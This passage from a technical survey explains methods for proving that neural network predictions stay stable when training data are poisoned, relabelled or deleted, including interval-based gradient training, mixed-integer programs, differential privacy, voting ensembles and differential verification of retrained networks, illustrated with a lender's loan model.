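The damage is easiest to see for a single weight and a convex loss with curvature $h$. A shared step multiplies the gap between two real runs by $1-\alpha h$, but it multiplies the width of the weight interval by $1+\alpha h$. This happens because the gradient interval is $h$ times as wide as the weight interval, and interval subtraction adds widths. Stability theory gives the same growth factor for the worst non-convex loss, so interval training loses all the benefit of convexity.

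In the earlier example of 320 steps of size 0.1 with a curvature of 1, this factor compounds to $1.8\times10^{13}$. Over ten steps it is only 2.6. Clipping prevents exponential growth because it keeps the average gradient between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. The interval can then widen by at most $2\alpha\kappa$ per step, but this is only the trivial limit from the earlier discussion of stability.

Lorenz and colleagues also analyse when interval training diverges, assuming a loss with a single minimum. Divergence starts once the weight interval contains the minimum. The gradients then have both signs, so the lower limit moves down and the upper limit moves up. This is why the upper limit rose to 2.017 in the second step above. The run that omits the record $c=-2$ stays at exactly 2, where its loss has its minimum.

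They conclude that fewer steps and a small step size help, and their experiments suggest that a good starting point does too. They trained classifiers on Two-Moons, a dataset of points in two interleaving half circles, and on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. Certified accuracy, the share of test examples that every network in the box classifies correctly, reached 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on the digits when training started from scratch. It was higher when they first trained on 100 points that nobody could tamper with.

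FullCert addresses a different threat from the lender's. It allows every training example to change, but each feature by at most 0.001 for Two-Moons and 0.0001 for the digits. The test input can change by the same amount. This could describe small measurement errors in all the customers' records, whereas a deletion removes one record completely and leaves the others unchanged.

### Separate worst cases

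AGT computes each weight's interval from the worst deletion for that weight. Suppose a second weight also has the value 2, but its gradients for the four records are 4, 1, 0 and −1. Its interval after one step is again $[1.833,2]$. The first weight falls to 1.833 only if the first record is missing, and the second weight does so only if the last record is missing. No single deletion lowers both that far, but the box still contains the corner where both are at 1.833. With 10,000 weights, the worst corner can combine the effects of many different deletions.

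AGT also computes the worst case separately for each batch. Reshef and colleagues trained for ten epochs with about 32 batches in each, so a deleted record would have been missing from ten of the roughly 320 steps, whereas AGT would allow for a deletion in every step. Sosnin and colleagues note that the bounds therefore hold even if $n$ records change in every batch. However, the lender cannot rely on the bounds for $32n$ deletions, because all the deletions might fall in the same batch.

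Larger batches reduce this problem in two ways. One missing record shifts the average gradient by an amount roughly proportional to $1/b$, and each epoch contains fewer batches, so AGT adds fewer imaginary deletions. When every batch is the whole dataset, the deleted record really is missing from every step, and this source of looseness nearly disappears, though AGT still allows the deleted record to differ from step to step. Fewer epochs also help because the intervals have less time to grow.

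When Sosnin and colleagues trained networks to predict household electricity use, larger batches gave tighter bounds, while higher learning rates and wider or deeper networks gave looser ones. Their other experiments also show how much the training has to suit the method. For example, one MNIST classifier was a linear model with only 32 features computed from each image as input, and it was trained for three steps with all 60,000 images in each batch.

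### The whole run as one optimisation problem

A solver can avoid these inconsistencies if it treats the whole training run as one problem. For removal, Sosnin and colleagues give each record $i$ a variable $s_i$, equal to 1 if the record is missing and 0 otherwise, and require the $s_i$ to add up to at most $n$. The weights at every step are also unknowns, linked by

$$\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}-\frac{\alpha}{b-\sum_i s_i}\sum_i(1-s_i)\,\delta_i^{(t)}$$

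where the sums run over the batch at step $t$ and $\delta_i^{(t)}$ is record $i$'s gradient. The same $s_i$ appears wherever training uses record $i$, so the solver must delete the same record for every weight and in every epoch.

Further constraints describe how each gradient depends on the weights. The forward pass uses the MILP encoding of ReLUs from the earlier section on verifying a box. The variable that records whether a neuron is on also gives the slope of its ReLU, so the backward pass can reuse it. Some constraints are quadratic because they multiply weights by activations or derivatives, so the full problem is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP).

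The encoding is exact for squared error and for the hinge loss, which is $\max(0,1-yf)$ for a label $y$ of 1 or −1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no exact encoding of this kind. Substitution doesn't need clipping here, but the new records must come from a bounded set, such as all records whose features lie between 0 and 1.

Minimising and maximising each final weight gives the smallest box that contains the family. The solver can also bound combinations of weights. In the earlier loan example, bounding $w_1-w_2$ would show that it is always zero, which is enough to complete the proof that failed over the box.

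The difficulty is the size of the program, which needs an integer variable for each combination of neuron, record and training step. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained for 320 steps on batches of 1,024 records, that is about 65 million integer variables. Verifying an already computed box of weight intervals for the same network needs at most 200.

### Relaxations and shorter windows

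Sosnin and colleagues simplify the program in three ways. They can let the whole-number variables take any value between 0 and 1, which allows the solver to delete half of one record and half of another. They can also replace each product of two unknowns with linear constraints known as a McCormick envelope. For a product $p=wx$ with $w$ in $[1,3]$ and $x$ in $[0,1]$, these are

$$p\ge x,\qquad p\ge 3x+w-3,\qquad p\le 3x,\qquad p\le x+w-1$$

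At $x=0.1$ they keep $p$ at or below 0.3, which is the true maximum. But at $w=2$ and $x=0.5$ they allow any $p$ from 0.5 to 1.5, although the product is exactly 1.

The remaining option is to split the training run into windows of a few steps. The solver computes a box at the end of each window and starts the next window from that box. This makes each problem smaller, but it discards the relations between weights at every boundary, and the changed record can differ from one window to the next.

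The comparison of these options used a linear classifier with ten parameters, trained on 128 points for 14 steps, with one training label allowed to flip. The table gives the total width of the ten weight intervals, with the running time in brackets. LP has neither whole-number variables nor quadratic constraints, QCP has only the quadratic constraints, and MILP has only the whole-number variables.

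| Steps per window | LP | QCP | MILP | MIQCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 (66 s) | 296 (74 min) | 208 (6 min) | 199 (5 min) |
| 3 | 275 (60 s) | 245 (8.0 h) | 78 (10.5 h) | 79 (15.1 h) |
| 5 | 244 (86 s) | 234 (8.5 h) | 56 (16.3 h) | 52 (15.2 h) |
| 7 | 229 (105 s) | 221 (7.0 h) | 66 (18.5 h) | 65 (18.8 h) |
| 14 (whole run) | 208 (157 s) | 202 (9.2 h) | 17 (2.5 h) | 15 (54 min) |

Interval AGT took 2.2 seconds and gave a total width of 340, about 22 times the width from the exact program. Solving each step exactly but separately reduced the total width only to 199. Most of the improvement comes from linking the steps, but linking them reduces the width much only in the versions that keep the whole-number variables.

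Surprisingly, the exact program for the whole run was also much faster than the windows of three to seven steps. This is probably because the whole run starts from known weights, while every window after the first starts from a wide box, which leaves the solver many more cases to rule out. The solver was limited to an hour per problem, which may explain why windows of seven steps gave looser results than windows of five, since a solver that runs out of time returns a bound that could still be tightened.

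The exact intervals could not be any narrower. When Sosnin and colleagues retrained the classifier with each of the 128 possible label flips, every interval limit matched the weight from at least one run. A problem this small does not need an optimiser, because the 128 short training runs give the same intervals. An optimiser becomes useful when there are too many possible datasets to list, as with ten deletions or real-valued changes, but those optimisation programs may be harder to solve.

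### Solving each step exactly

*MIBP-Cert* by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), originally named BiCert, solves each training step exactly. For every weight, it uses a mixed-integer program covering the forward pass, loss, backward pass and update to find the lowest and highest new value. Only these intervals carry over to the next step.

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the gain with a network that has two inputs, each between 0 and 2. Its output is

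$$-\max(0,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$$

Interval propagation bounds the two ReLUs separately, at $[0,4]$ and $[0,2]$, so it places the output between −4 and 2. But the second ReLU reaches 2 only when $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0$, where the first is also 2. The exact program finds a maximum of 0.

It also deals with the subtraction problem. In the second step of the one-weight example, an exact solution uses the same weight for the starting point and the gradients, which gives the true range, $[1.683,2]$. Lorenz and colleagues say this avoids the divergence seen with plain intervals.

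The boxes between steps can still grow. For example, with three weights and the convex loss $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2+w_3)^2$, the gradient for each weight is $w_1+w_2+w_3$. With a step size of 0.1, the new value of the first weight is $0.9w_1-0.1w_2-0.1w_3$. If all three intervals have radius $r$, the exact new radius is $0.9r+0.1r+0.1r=1.1r$. Real runs never move apart on this loss, but the box grows by 10% per step because it includes corners that no run reaches. In the table, the MIQCP with one-step windows, which works in essentially the same way as MIBP-Cert, shows a similar loss of precision, with a total width of 199 instead of 15. Some of that difference comes from allowing a different label flip in every step.

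MIBP-Cert's perturbation models are more flexible than FullCert's. For instance, the analyst can specify that a feature may only increase, or that records of one class stay fixed. The earlier salary example, in which only women's salaries may rise and by at most $10,000, can be specified this way. Features can be categories as well as numbers. MIBP-Cert can also limit how many values change, but only when every training step uses the full dataset. It does not cover deletion, because the changed dataset always has as many records as the original.

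This method requires solving two optimisation problems per weight at every step. For 10,000 weights and 320 steps, that is 6.4 million problems, whereas AGT needs one interval calculation per step.

### Proving the property without a box

Even the smallest box contains networks that no dataset produces. In the label-flipping experiment, Sosnin and colleagues certified slightly fewer points with the exact intervals than the number whose label really stayed the same under every flip. Because the intervals were exact, this gap came from treating the weights as independent.

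*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) replaces the box with a single mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP) that encodes the data changes, the training run and the finished model's predictions. A solver then searches for an allowed change to the dataset that makes the model violate the property. If it finds one, it returns the changed dataset as a counterexample, which no method based on a box can do. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every allowed dataset. The paper describes this as the first sound and complete method for certifying models against training-time attacks.

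The method still assumes fixed initial weights and a fixed data order, and it covers bounded changes and substitutions. A lender could adapt it to deletions by using the removal constraints above. But the lender would have to solve a new program for every applicant or group it wanted to check, whereas it can compute a box once and reuse it. So far the method has produced exact results only for small linear models.

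## What have bounds on the training procedure certified, and how do they compare with other guarantees?

Researchers have used AGT to certify networks against tampered or deleted training data, and to release predictions privately. Nearly all the results come from its fast interval version. The strength of a result depends largely on how much of the network was trained on data that included the uncertain records.

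### Poisoned training data

Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons from scratch to predict household electricity use, in batches of 10,000 records. They obtained a meaningful upper bound on its mean squared error even when an attacker could alter every record in a batch by a small amount. The bound rose as they allowed larger alterations.

The MNIST experiment allowed an attacker to change labels but not images. Its linear model used 32 features from a principal component analysis of the images. Changing labels doesn't affect those features, so the proof can treat them as fixed. Deleting an image would change them slightly, and a proof about deletions would have to allow for that.

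When few labels could flip, AGT certified more test images than randomised smoothing, an approach that Rosenfeld and colleagues developed for linear models. Partition and aggregation, the voting method discussed below, gave stronger guarantees than AGT at every number of flips tested, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, whereas AGT took a few seconds.

For larger networks, Sosnin and colleagues trained only the last layers on data that might be poisoned. One network, with two convolutional layers, classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal. They first trained it without scans of Drusen, the rarest of three abnormalities in the OCTMNIST dataset. Then they froze the convolutional layers and trained the final dense layer in batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing Drusen.

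A guaranteed accuracy below the pre-trained network's is useless, because skipping the fine-tuning would be safer. The guarantee fell to that level when an attacker could change the features of about 500 scans per batch by slightly more than 0.02. When the attacker could change only labels, the guarantee fell to the same level at about 600 scans, or 20% of the Drusen scans in each batch. It weakened faster when the attacker could change both features and labels.

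Backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also alters the test image, were much harder to rule out. Even with clean training data, changes of 0.009 to the test images reduced certified accuracy to below 50%.

The same approach worked for a network that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos, then fine-tuned only its dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting. Fine-tuning improved the predictions, but the certified limit on the error rose with the number of steering labels that could be wrong and was very sensitive to how wrong each could be.

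### Arbitrary records and deletions

In all these experiments an attacker could change only labels or make limited changes to features. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) allows up to $k$ records to be added or removed, and the added records may contain anything. This requires clipping, as substitution does. A prediction certified against these changes also stays the same after any $k$ deletions.

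Wicker and colleagues fine-tuned the dense layer of the retinal network on 7,754 Drusen scans. For small $k$, they certified well over 90% of the test predictions as unchanged. After fine-tuning, accuracy on Drusen scans ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending heavily on the clipping level. Stronger clipping increased the share of certified predictions but reduced accuracy.

They also classified film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. They used the language model GPT-2 to turn each review into 768 numbers, then trained a new network with 100 hidden neurons on these. It reached nearly 80% accuracy, and they certified some predictions for $k$ as high as 50. Certified training took 55 seconds instead of 25. The guarantees weakened as training continued, so stopping early gave stronger ones.

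Both results assume that the pre-training data stay the same. If the convolutional layers or GPT-2 had also been trained on a customer's record, the certificate would not cover deleting that record. This is another reason for the lender to pre-train on records that nobody can ask it to erase.

Sosnin and colleagues suggest using deletion certificates to postpone retraining. After a deletion request, the lender could keep the old network running until it has time to retrain, and answer only the applicants whose decisions it has certified, since the retrained network would give them the same answers. However, the lender used the deleted record to compute the box, so that record may still affect which applicants get an answer.

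### Local and smooth sensitivity

Private prediction leaves the network unchanged and adds noise to each answer before release. The amount of noise depends on the answer's sensitivity, which is how much it can change when one record does. If refusal is 0 and approval is 1, the global sensitivity is 1, because some pair of neighbouring datasets gives different decisions. The standard method adds Laplace noise of scale $1/\epsilon$ and approves if the result exceeds 0.5. At $\epsilon=1$, this reverses 30% of decisions.

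Local sensitivity considers only datasets that differ from the lender's own in one record. It is 0 for an applicant far from the decision boundary, so noise scaled to it would be absent for that applicant. The presence or absence of noise could then reveal a record, much as LUCID's threshold can, because local sensitivity can be 0 for one dataset and 1 for its neighbour.

Nissim and colleagues proposed smooth sensitivity to solve this problem. It also considers datasets further away, but gives them less weight:

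$$SS^\beta(D)=\max_{k\ge0}\;e^{-\beta k}A^k(D)$$

Here $A^k(D)$ is the highest local sensitivity of any dataset within $k$ changes of $D$. Moving to a neighbouring dataset changes $k$ by at most one, so smooth sensitivity changes by at most a factor of $e^\beta$.

Calculating this exactly for a neural network is infeasible, but a stability certificate gives an upper bound. If no set of $n'$ substitutions can change the decision, then $A^k$ is 0 for every $k<n'$, and therefore $SS^\beta\le e^{-\beta n'}$. The lender can then use Cauchy noise of scale $6\,SS^\beta/\epsilon$, with $\beta$ at most $\epsilon/6$. At $\epsilon=1$ this gives:

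| Certified number of substitutions | Scale of Cauchy noise | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 47% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 37% |
| 13 | 0.69 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.21 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.0014 | 0.09% |

A certificate that covers one substitution gives worse results than ordinary Laplace noise, because Cauchy noise has much heavier tails. The certificate starts to help once it covers 13 substitutions, and at $\epsilon=0.1$ it would have to cover more than 130. Certificates that cover many changes therefore matter here, even though the privacy guarantee concerns only one person.

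In the retinal experiment, Wicker and colleagues kept accuracy high at values of $\epsilon$ up to ten times smaller than they could with global sensitivity. The gains were greatest when the classes were well separated or the dataset was large. As with LUCID, $\epsilon$ is for a single query, and the total grows with each additional query.

There seems to be a gap in how they apply the bound. To save time, they compute boxes for only a few values of $k$ and use the largest value they can certify. Suppose the lender has boxes for 10 and 50 substitutions, and changing one record lowers the number it could certify for an applicant from 50 to 49. It would then have to use 10, and at $\epsilon=1$ the noise would grow almost 800-fold, while the privacy proof allows a factor of only $e^{1/6}\approx1.18$. Computing a box for every number of substitutions up to a fixed limit would avoid such jumps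 but take more training runs.

### Private regression and private training

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, extend the method to numerical predictions, such as interest rates. If nothing limits the prediction, global sensitivity may be infinite, and no finite amount of Laplace noise is enough. With $[y_L^k,y_U^k]$ as the certified range of the prediction after $k$ changes, they bound $A^k$ by

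$$\max\big(y_U^{k+1}-y_L^k,\;y_U^k-y_L^{k+1}\big)$$

The bound uses $k+1$ because it compares a dataset $k$ changes away with one of its neighbours.

Suppose the lender's network predicts a rate of 5%, and each changed record widens the range by 0.1 percentage points in each direction. The bound on $A^k$ is then $0.1(2k+1)$. At $\epsilon=1$ the weighted maximum is about 0.48, so the Cauchy noise has scale 2.9. Half the time, the noise would shift the rate by more than 2.9 percentage points, so the lender couldn't use the guarantee even though it is finite.

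Ghitu and Wicker report that their method beats PATE by several orders of magnitude on a toy problem and on California house prices. PATE trains models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their combined answer. Ghitu and Wicker fill the gaps between the values of $k$ they compute in the same way as Wicker and colleagues, so the same objection applies.

They also use AGT to train private networks. Their algorithm, Abstract Gradient Sampling, trains for some steps while computing boxes, then adds noise to the weights according to the boxes' widths. The noisy weights are private, so the boxes shrink to single points and training continues. The privacy losses from these releases add up, but as with DP-SGD, later uses of the private weights add nothing.

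On MNIST and IMDb, Ghitu and Wicker found that their method outperformed DP-SGD at small $\epsilon$ when both used the same batch size, learning rate and other settings. That comparison doesn't show how DP-SGD would perform with settings tuned for it. They acknowledge that their bounds work for fewer kinds of model.

The number of weights is a serious obstacle. For $p$ weights, the version with Cauchy noise requires $\beta\le\epsilon/(6p)$. With 10,000 weights and $\epsilon=1$, the discount factor for a dataset in which all 30,000 records are different is still $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$. Smooth sensitivity is meant to depend mainly on the lender's own dataset, but here it depends almost as much on the worst possible dataset.

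### From weight bounds to test loss

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use the same boxes to bound the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. The gap is small if replacing one training example has little effect on the loss on other examples, and AGT can bound this effect.

For each chosen number of substitutions $k$, they compute a box and then bound the loss on each validation example across all the networks in it. The width of this range limits how much the loss can differ between any two of the networks. Averaging the widths over the validation set, with a correction for its limited size, gives a bound on stability that holds for every dataset near the observed one. Let $U_k$ be this bound for datasets up to $k$ substitutions away. It comes from the box for $k+1$ substitutions. They combine the bounds in the same way as smooth sensitivity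 does:

$$B=\max_k\;U_k\,e^{-\beta k}$$

Knowing $B$ for one dataset isn't enough, because the expected gap is an average over all the training sets one might have drawn. But $B$ is an upper bound on a quantity that changes by at most a factor of $e^\beta$ when one example changes, so this quantity is unlikely to be far from typical for the observed dataset. With probability at least $1-\delta$ (less the small chance that the validation estimates fail),

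$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;B\,\exp\!\Big(\beta\sqrt{\tfrac n2\ln\tfrac1\delta}+\tfrac{n\beta^2}{8}\Big)$$

The default choice is $\beta=1/\sqrt n$. With $\delta=0.05$ the exponential factor is then 3.9, whatever the size of the dataset.

The loss must have a finite range over every network that training could reach, and clipping the gradients helps to ensure this. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradients clipped at 0.1 and 200 steps, no weight can move more than 1 from its initial value, even if every training example is replaced.

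Most of the classifiers in the experiments had one hidden layer of 16 neurons and were trained on 500 examples. They separated half-moons, odd from even digits in MNIST, and animals from other objects in ImageNet, using features from a fixed ResNet-18. For detecting hate speech on Twitter, the features came from three recent language models, including Gemma-4-E2B.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker describe their bounds as orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds, though they plot them as curves and give no table of values. They also report that the bounds are competitive with numerical estimates that carry no guarantee. Computing bounds for 100 values of $k$ took between 2.0 and 3.5 seconds for a network trained for 100 steps. The bounds were tighter with stronger clipping and looser with more layers.

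The correction for validation data limits how small the bound can be. With 1,000 validation examples and 100 values of $k$, the bound cannot fall below about 7% of the range of possible losses, even if the boxes have zero width. That range can be large because the loss is cross-entropy, which has no upper limit of its own.

The bound is also on the expected gap, but the lender would like to know the gap for the network it has. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a bound on that gap. With 500 examples and 95% confidence, this second bound is at least 56 times the largest possible change in loss when every training example may be replaced, so it will usually be far too large to be useful.

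### Partition and aggregation

Other guarantees do not bound the weights. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate groups, train a network on each and combine the networks' predictions by vote. Deleting a record affects only the network trained on it, however far that network's weights move.

Suppose the lender divides 30,000 records into 50 groups of 600. For some applicant, 41 networks vote to approve and 9 to refuse. In the worst case, each deletion switches a different network from approval to refusal. After $r$ deletions the vote is $41-r$ to $9+r$, so approval keeps its majority as long as $r\le15$, and a sixteenth deletion could produce a tie. An applicant with a vote of 26 to 24 gets no guarantee, because a single deletion could produce a tie.

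A substitution counts as two changes if the new record can join a different group from the old one, because it may then affect two networks. The winner of the 41 to 9 vote is guaranteed to stay the same under up to seven such substitutions. This holds whatever the replacement records contain, and it doesn't require clipping.

The lender has to assign each record using only information in that record, such as the customer number. If the lender instead cut a list into blocks of 600, deleting the first record would move others from one block to the next and affect all 50 networks. The networks also can't share anything learned from the whole dataset, including a learning rate tuned on it.

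The lender can extend the guarantee to a neighbourhood of inputs by verifying each network separately. Suppose it proves that 35 of the 41 approving networks approve every input in the neighbourhood. Counting the other 15 networks as refusals gives a worst-case vote of 35 to 15, so the guarantee holds for up to nine deletions.

This method therefore works even for the deep networks on which a weight enclosure fails. However, each network learns from only 2% of the data. With 3,000 groups, as in the MNIST comparison, each would learn from about 20 images. Using more networks also requires more storage and more computation per prediction.

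Deletion takes less computation because only one small network needs retraining. SISA, an unlearning method from Bourtoule and colleagues, relies on the same idea. Wicker and colleagues point out that many simultaneous requests could still take every network out of service. With 50 groups, this takes about 225 random requests on average. If AGT certified each network's prediction for ten deletions, it would take at least 11 requests per group, or 550 in total.

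### Selective ensembles

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021), Black, Leino and Fredrikson also use a vote, but every network trains on all the data with its own random seed. The ensemble gives the most common label if a statistical test shows that its lead is unlikely to be due to chance, and otherwise abstains. With two labels and a two-sided test at the 5% level, at least nine of ten networks must agree, or at least 33 of 50.

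If the lender's 41 to 9 vote came from such an ensemble, it would support a claim about the training procedure, namely that the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a label other than the one most training runs would give. Two independently trained ensembles would therefore rarely give an applicant opposite answers, although one might abstain. The margin would not guarantee anything about deletions, because removing one record could change all 50 networks.

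The claim covers the runs that the lender sampled from. If only the seed varied, it applies only to the current dataset. The lender could also leave out a random record in each run, but like any sample of deletions, this could miss the deletion that matters.

Selective ensembles don't change the training procedure or need a fixed seed, so they suit large networks. But they require training every network on the full data, and they leave some applicants without an automatic decision. A lender could send those applications to staff.

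### Differentially private training

DP-SGD makes a statement about probabilities. Suppose that, over the random noise in training, the lender's procedure approves an applicant with probability 0.9. If the procedure is $(\epsilon,0)$-differentially private with $\epsilon=1$, one deletion can raise the probability of refusal from 0.1 to at most $0.1e\approx0.27$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ the limit is 0.11. After ten deletions at $\epsilon=0.1$ it is again 0.27, because the $\epsilon$ values add up. (DP-SGD normally has a small positive $\delta$, which raises these limits slightly.)

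This guarantee covers every applicant without verification, but it doesn't ensure that retraining will leave a decision unchanged. If an applicant's approval probability is 0.9, two independent training runs on identical data will disagree about that applicant 18% of the time.

The lender would have to clip each record's gradient and add noise at every step. The main drawback is lost accuracy, as in the comparison with LUCID.

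### Exact certificates for very wide networks

As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training with suitable initial weights and small steps has the same result as a simpler method called kernel regression. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are from the network's point of view. Let $K$ contain the similarities between all pairs of training records, and let $k(x)$ contain those between an applicant $x$ and each record. With squared loss and regularisation of strength $\lambda$, the score is

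$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i y_i,\qquad a=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(x)$$

where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. The coefficients $a_i$ don't depend on the labels, so flipping a label lowers the score by $2a_iy_i$. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.30 and the largest values of $a_iy_i$ are 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03. The worst three flips lower the score by 0.26 and the worst four by 0.32, so the approval survives any three flips but not every set of four.

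Deletions also have an exact formula. Writing $G$ for $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and $f_{-i}$ for the model trained without record $i$,

$$f_{-i}(x)=f(x)-a_i\,\frac{(Gy)_i}{G_{ii}}$$

The lender could therefore calculate the effect of every possible deletion without retraining, which answers its original question completely for this kind of model.

Classifiers that use the hinge loss have no such formula. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues instead write the conditions for an optimal model as constraints in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and solve it to find the worst set of label flips. Changes to features are harder to handle because they alter the kernel matrix $K$.

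The matrix $K$ has one row and one column per training record. For 30,000 records it takes up 7.2 gigabytes, and inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of records. The more fundamental limitation is that the certificate is exact only for the infinitely wide model. To apply it to a network with 100 neurons per layer, the lender would need a bound on the difference between that network and the infinitely wide model. The bound would have to hold both before and after the deletion and be smaller than the applicant's margin.

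## Can a proof about one network be carried over to its retrained successor?

Most of the guarantees so far cover networks that nobody has trained yet. The lender's problem is often easier because it has already verified its current network and trained a new one after a customer asked for their data to be deleted. It can run both networks on any list of known applicants and compare the decisions. Covering future applicants still requires a proof, but reusing the old network and its proof may reduce the computation needed.

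### Comparing two networks neuron by neuron

Suppose a neuron in the old network computes $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and the same neuron in the retrained network computes $\max(0,1.02x_1-x_2)$, with both features between 0 and 1. Separate analyses put the old output in $[0,1]$ and the new one in $[0,1.02]$, so they only bound the difference, new minus old, between −1 and 1.02. But the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by $0.02x_1$, which is between 0 and 0.02, and a ReLU cannot enlarge a difference or reverse its sign. The true range is therefore $[0,0.02]$, about a hundred times narrower.

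Differential verification tracks this difference from layer to layer, much as LUCID does when it compares a network with a hyper-network. Paulsen and colleagues introduced it in the tools ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, and Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, present a faster tool called VeryDiff. If a layer outputs $h$ in the old network and $h'$ in the new one, and the next layer's weights are $W$ and $W'$, then (leaving out the biases)

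$$W'h'-Wh=(W'-W)\,h+W'(h'-h)$$

The first term comes from the change in this layer's weights, and the second is the difference carried forward from the previous layer. If the example neuron's output weight rises from 2 to 2.01, the score rises by at most $0.01\times1+2.01\times0.02=0.0502$ and never falls. A lender that approves applicants above a fixed score therefore knows that the new network will approve everyone the old one approved. Subtracting the two networks' separate score ranges would give −2 to 2.05, which doesn't rule out a lower score for some applicants.

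If both neurons are on, a ReLU leaves their difference unchanged, and if both are off, the difference becomes zero. Each neuron can be on, off, or possibly either, which gives nine combinations, and VeryDiff has to add a new approximation in only three. It describes activations with zonotopes, which are like ModelStar's star sets except that each variable ranges freely between −1 and 1. If the bounds are too loose, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and tries again.

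Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without difference tracking on MNIST networks from which they or others had removed neurons or weights (pruning). The longer preprint, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), gives the number of cases proved:

| Property | How the new network was made | With tracking | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores differ by less than 1 | Pruning | 352 | 23 |
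| Scores differ by less than 1 | Pruning and further training | 484 | 106 |
| Same label | Pruning | 885 | 895 |
| Same label | Pruning and further training | 1,401 | 1,433 |

VeryDiff also outperformed other tools at bounding how much two networks' scores differ. On pruned collision-avoidance networks, it proved 150 cases, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved 121. VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster on the cases both proved. It was also faster than NeuroDiff, with a median speedup of 43 times on these networks and 4.5 times on MNIST.

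### Why small differences don't settle labels

The bottom half of the table is a problem for the lender, which cares about decisions. If tracking shows that retraining lowers any score by at most 0.05, an applicant whom the old network approved with a score of exactly 0 may now get −0.05, so the bound cannot rule out a changed decision near the boundary. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits every form of differential verification, regardless of the shapes it uses to enclose the activations.

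An applicant who scored at least 0.1 is safe, however, because the new score is at least 0.05. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a property that covers only confident predictions. The new network must give the same label as the old one to every input in a region where the old network's softmax probability for some label is at least $\delta$. They replace this condition with a linear one on the old network's scores,

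$$z_i-z_j\ge\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\quad\text{for every other label }j$$

which requires a gap of 2.2 for $\delta=0.9$ and 4.6 for $\delta=0.99$. For two labels the conditions are equivalent. For five labels and $\delta=0.9$, the linear condition also admits some inputs with a confidence as low as 0.69, so the proof has to cover more than it needs to and may fail needlessly.

LUCID's thresholds apply the same idea to a whole leave-one-out family, whereas VeryDiff checks a threshold the user chooses for one successor whose weights are known.

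To test the property, Teuber and colleagues trained small classifiers of particle collisions, pruned 10% to 50% of their neurons and trained them for up to one more epoch. VeryDiff proved the property in 77 of 1,600 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. On the cases that both solved, VeryDiff was typically 324 times faster. The totals are low mostly because the property usually did not hold. *Revisiting Differential Verification* reports counterexamples in 1,427 of the cases. Some of the pruned networks had dropped from about 75% accuracy to 35%, so they must often have disagreed with the originals.

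The advantage also depends on how similar the two networks' weights are. On networks that classify rice grains, tracking differences typically made VeryDiff more than 100 times faster when the absolute weight difference was below 20. The speedup shrank as the difference grew, and it was smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

All these successors started from the old network's weights, but the lender retrains from the initial weights. If it also changes the seed, matching neurons may be in different positions, and the difference between two unrelated neurons' outputs is as large as the outputs themselves. The lender can try reordering the neurons first, but that rarely brings the weights close together.

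### Reusing the old proof

Another option is to verify the new network on its own but reuse the plan of the old network's proof. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) do this in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* with a tool called IVAN.

Complete verifiers often use branch and bound, which LUCID applied to groups of networks. IVAN's main version splits on neurons instead. The verifier computes a lower bound on the score, and if the bound is too low to prove approval, it picks a ReLU and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. Fixing the ReLU's state removes the error in approximating it and usually tightens the bound. The verifier repeats this until it has proved every case or found a counterexample, and the splits form a tree of cases.

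The bounds in the old tree can't be reused for the new network because the weights have changed. But the cases are still exhaustive, since each ReLU is either on or off whatever the weights are. IVAN can therefore start with the final cases of the old proof and split further only where one fails, while remaining sound and complete.

In Ugare and colleagues' small example, the old proof needed bounds for nine problems, four that it split and five final cases. Reusing the old proof's tree of splits leaves only the five final cases to check. IVAN also records how much each split raised the lower bound, using the smaller gain of its two branches. It removes splits that gained little and keeps one of the two branches below each. In the example, it removes the first split, leaving three cases, all of which are verified on the new network. If more splits are needed, IVAN favours the neurons that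 helped most in the old proof.

The measured gains are moderate. On image classifiers whose weights had been rounded to 8 or 16 bits (quantisation), IVAN was 2.4 times faster on average than starting from scratch, and on collision-avoidance networks it was 3.8 times faster. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Long proofs benefited most, while short ones became slightly slower.

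Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times faster than verifying from scratch on all five image classifiers. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of them, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. They consider even the 2% change larger overall than the changes made by quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning. None of these tests involved retraining from the initial weights, which could change the weights much more.

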